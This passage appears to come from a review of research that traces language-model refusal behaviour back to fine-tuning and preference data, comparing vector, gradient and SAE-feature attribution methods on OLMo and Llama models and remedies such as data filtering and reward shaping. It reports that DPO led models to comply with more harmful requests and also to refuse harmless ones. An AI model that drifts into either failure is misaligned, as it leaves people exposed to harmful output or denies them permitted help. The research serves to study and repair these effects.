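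Ranking the full dataset with the vector took about 12 hours on one H100 processor and cost roughly $30. The gradient method took 128 hours and cost $320, and the judge cost $500. These figures exclude the search for the 150 requests. For that search, Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 responses to each of 8,000 candidates from both versions of the model, with and without a format instruction. Another language model therefore had to score 3.2 million responses, whereas the judge needed to score only about 760,000 to rank the whole dataset. A smaller search might have been enough, but the saving for a single behaviour is less clear than it first appears.

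### The part of the path that each method covers

SMDA describes the features in more detail. It estimates how training on a particular refusal would affect features for violence, trivia or copyright, and whether it would do so through the activations or the tendency to refuse. But the estimates cover only one training step and use an approximate rule, while the actual fine-tuning took nearly 40 steps. Nobody checked whether the same coefficients changed in the retrained models or whether altering the features would change refusal.

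Xiao and Aranguri have stronger evidence for the roles of both the vector and the selected pairs. Steering shows that the vector can produce the behaviour, and retraining shows that the pairs contribute to it. But one vector averaged over 150 requests doesn't separate the features involved. It might combine weaker refusal, closer attention to format instructions and a preference for explicit fiction.

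Neither study shows that the selected examples changed refusal through the features or the vector. Showing this would require the kind of mediation analysis used in a crossed experiment. For the OLMo model, researchers would swap the activation along $b$ between the models trained on the full and filtered datasets. If the examples changed refusal through the vector, the model trained on the full dataset should start refusing again, and the model trained on the filtered dataset should start complying.

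### Later work on the same problem

No independent group seems to have replicated either method in full. Xiao and Aranguri found a stronger version of the harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 32B but did not repeat the attribution on that model. The nearest outside test is Rosser and Lee's SFT filtering study, which included an adapted version of the activation method.

Goodfire has also extended the work. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), including Aranguri, used SAE features to predict what DPO would change before running it. They grouped related features and measured how much more often each group was active in the accepted responses than in the rejected ones. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on Dolci, the preference data for OLMo 3, and compared their predictions with the changes in the model's own responses.

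The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed, and 58% when they were made for particular kinds of prompt. The test used prompts from Dolci, so it doesn't show how well the predictions would hold for unfamiliar prompts. The model refused fewer unsafe requests, as predicted.

The same loss appeared in four Llama and OLMo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. After DPO, the models complied with more harmful requests but also refused fewer harmless ones. The SMDA experiment showed the reverse trade-off.

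Bhalla and colleagues compared several remedies. Filtering the data was less effective than reward shaping, which keeps the data but changes what the training rewards. If $r$ is the original reward for a response and $s$ measures how strongly the response shows an unwanted concept, the new reward is

$$r' = r - \lambda s.$$

Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can at most stop the data from teaching a behavior, whereas a larger $\lambda$ can train the model toward the opposite behavior, much as swapping labels does. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary that also advertises the company's software, says more optimistically that removing the faults from the data removes the fault from the model. Ai2 (2026), which created OLMo and Dolci, describes the findings and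 quotes Goodfire's researchers but adds no experiments of its own.

Filtering also failed for one kind of objectionable fan fiction, which DPO had made the model more willing to write. Bhalla and colleagues removed the matching examples from the preference data, but DPO still strengthened the tendency somewhat. They then found a substantially larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. The model had probably learned the tendency during SFT, and other preference pairs were enough to strengthen it. Ranking only the preference data would not have revealed the earlier source.
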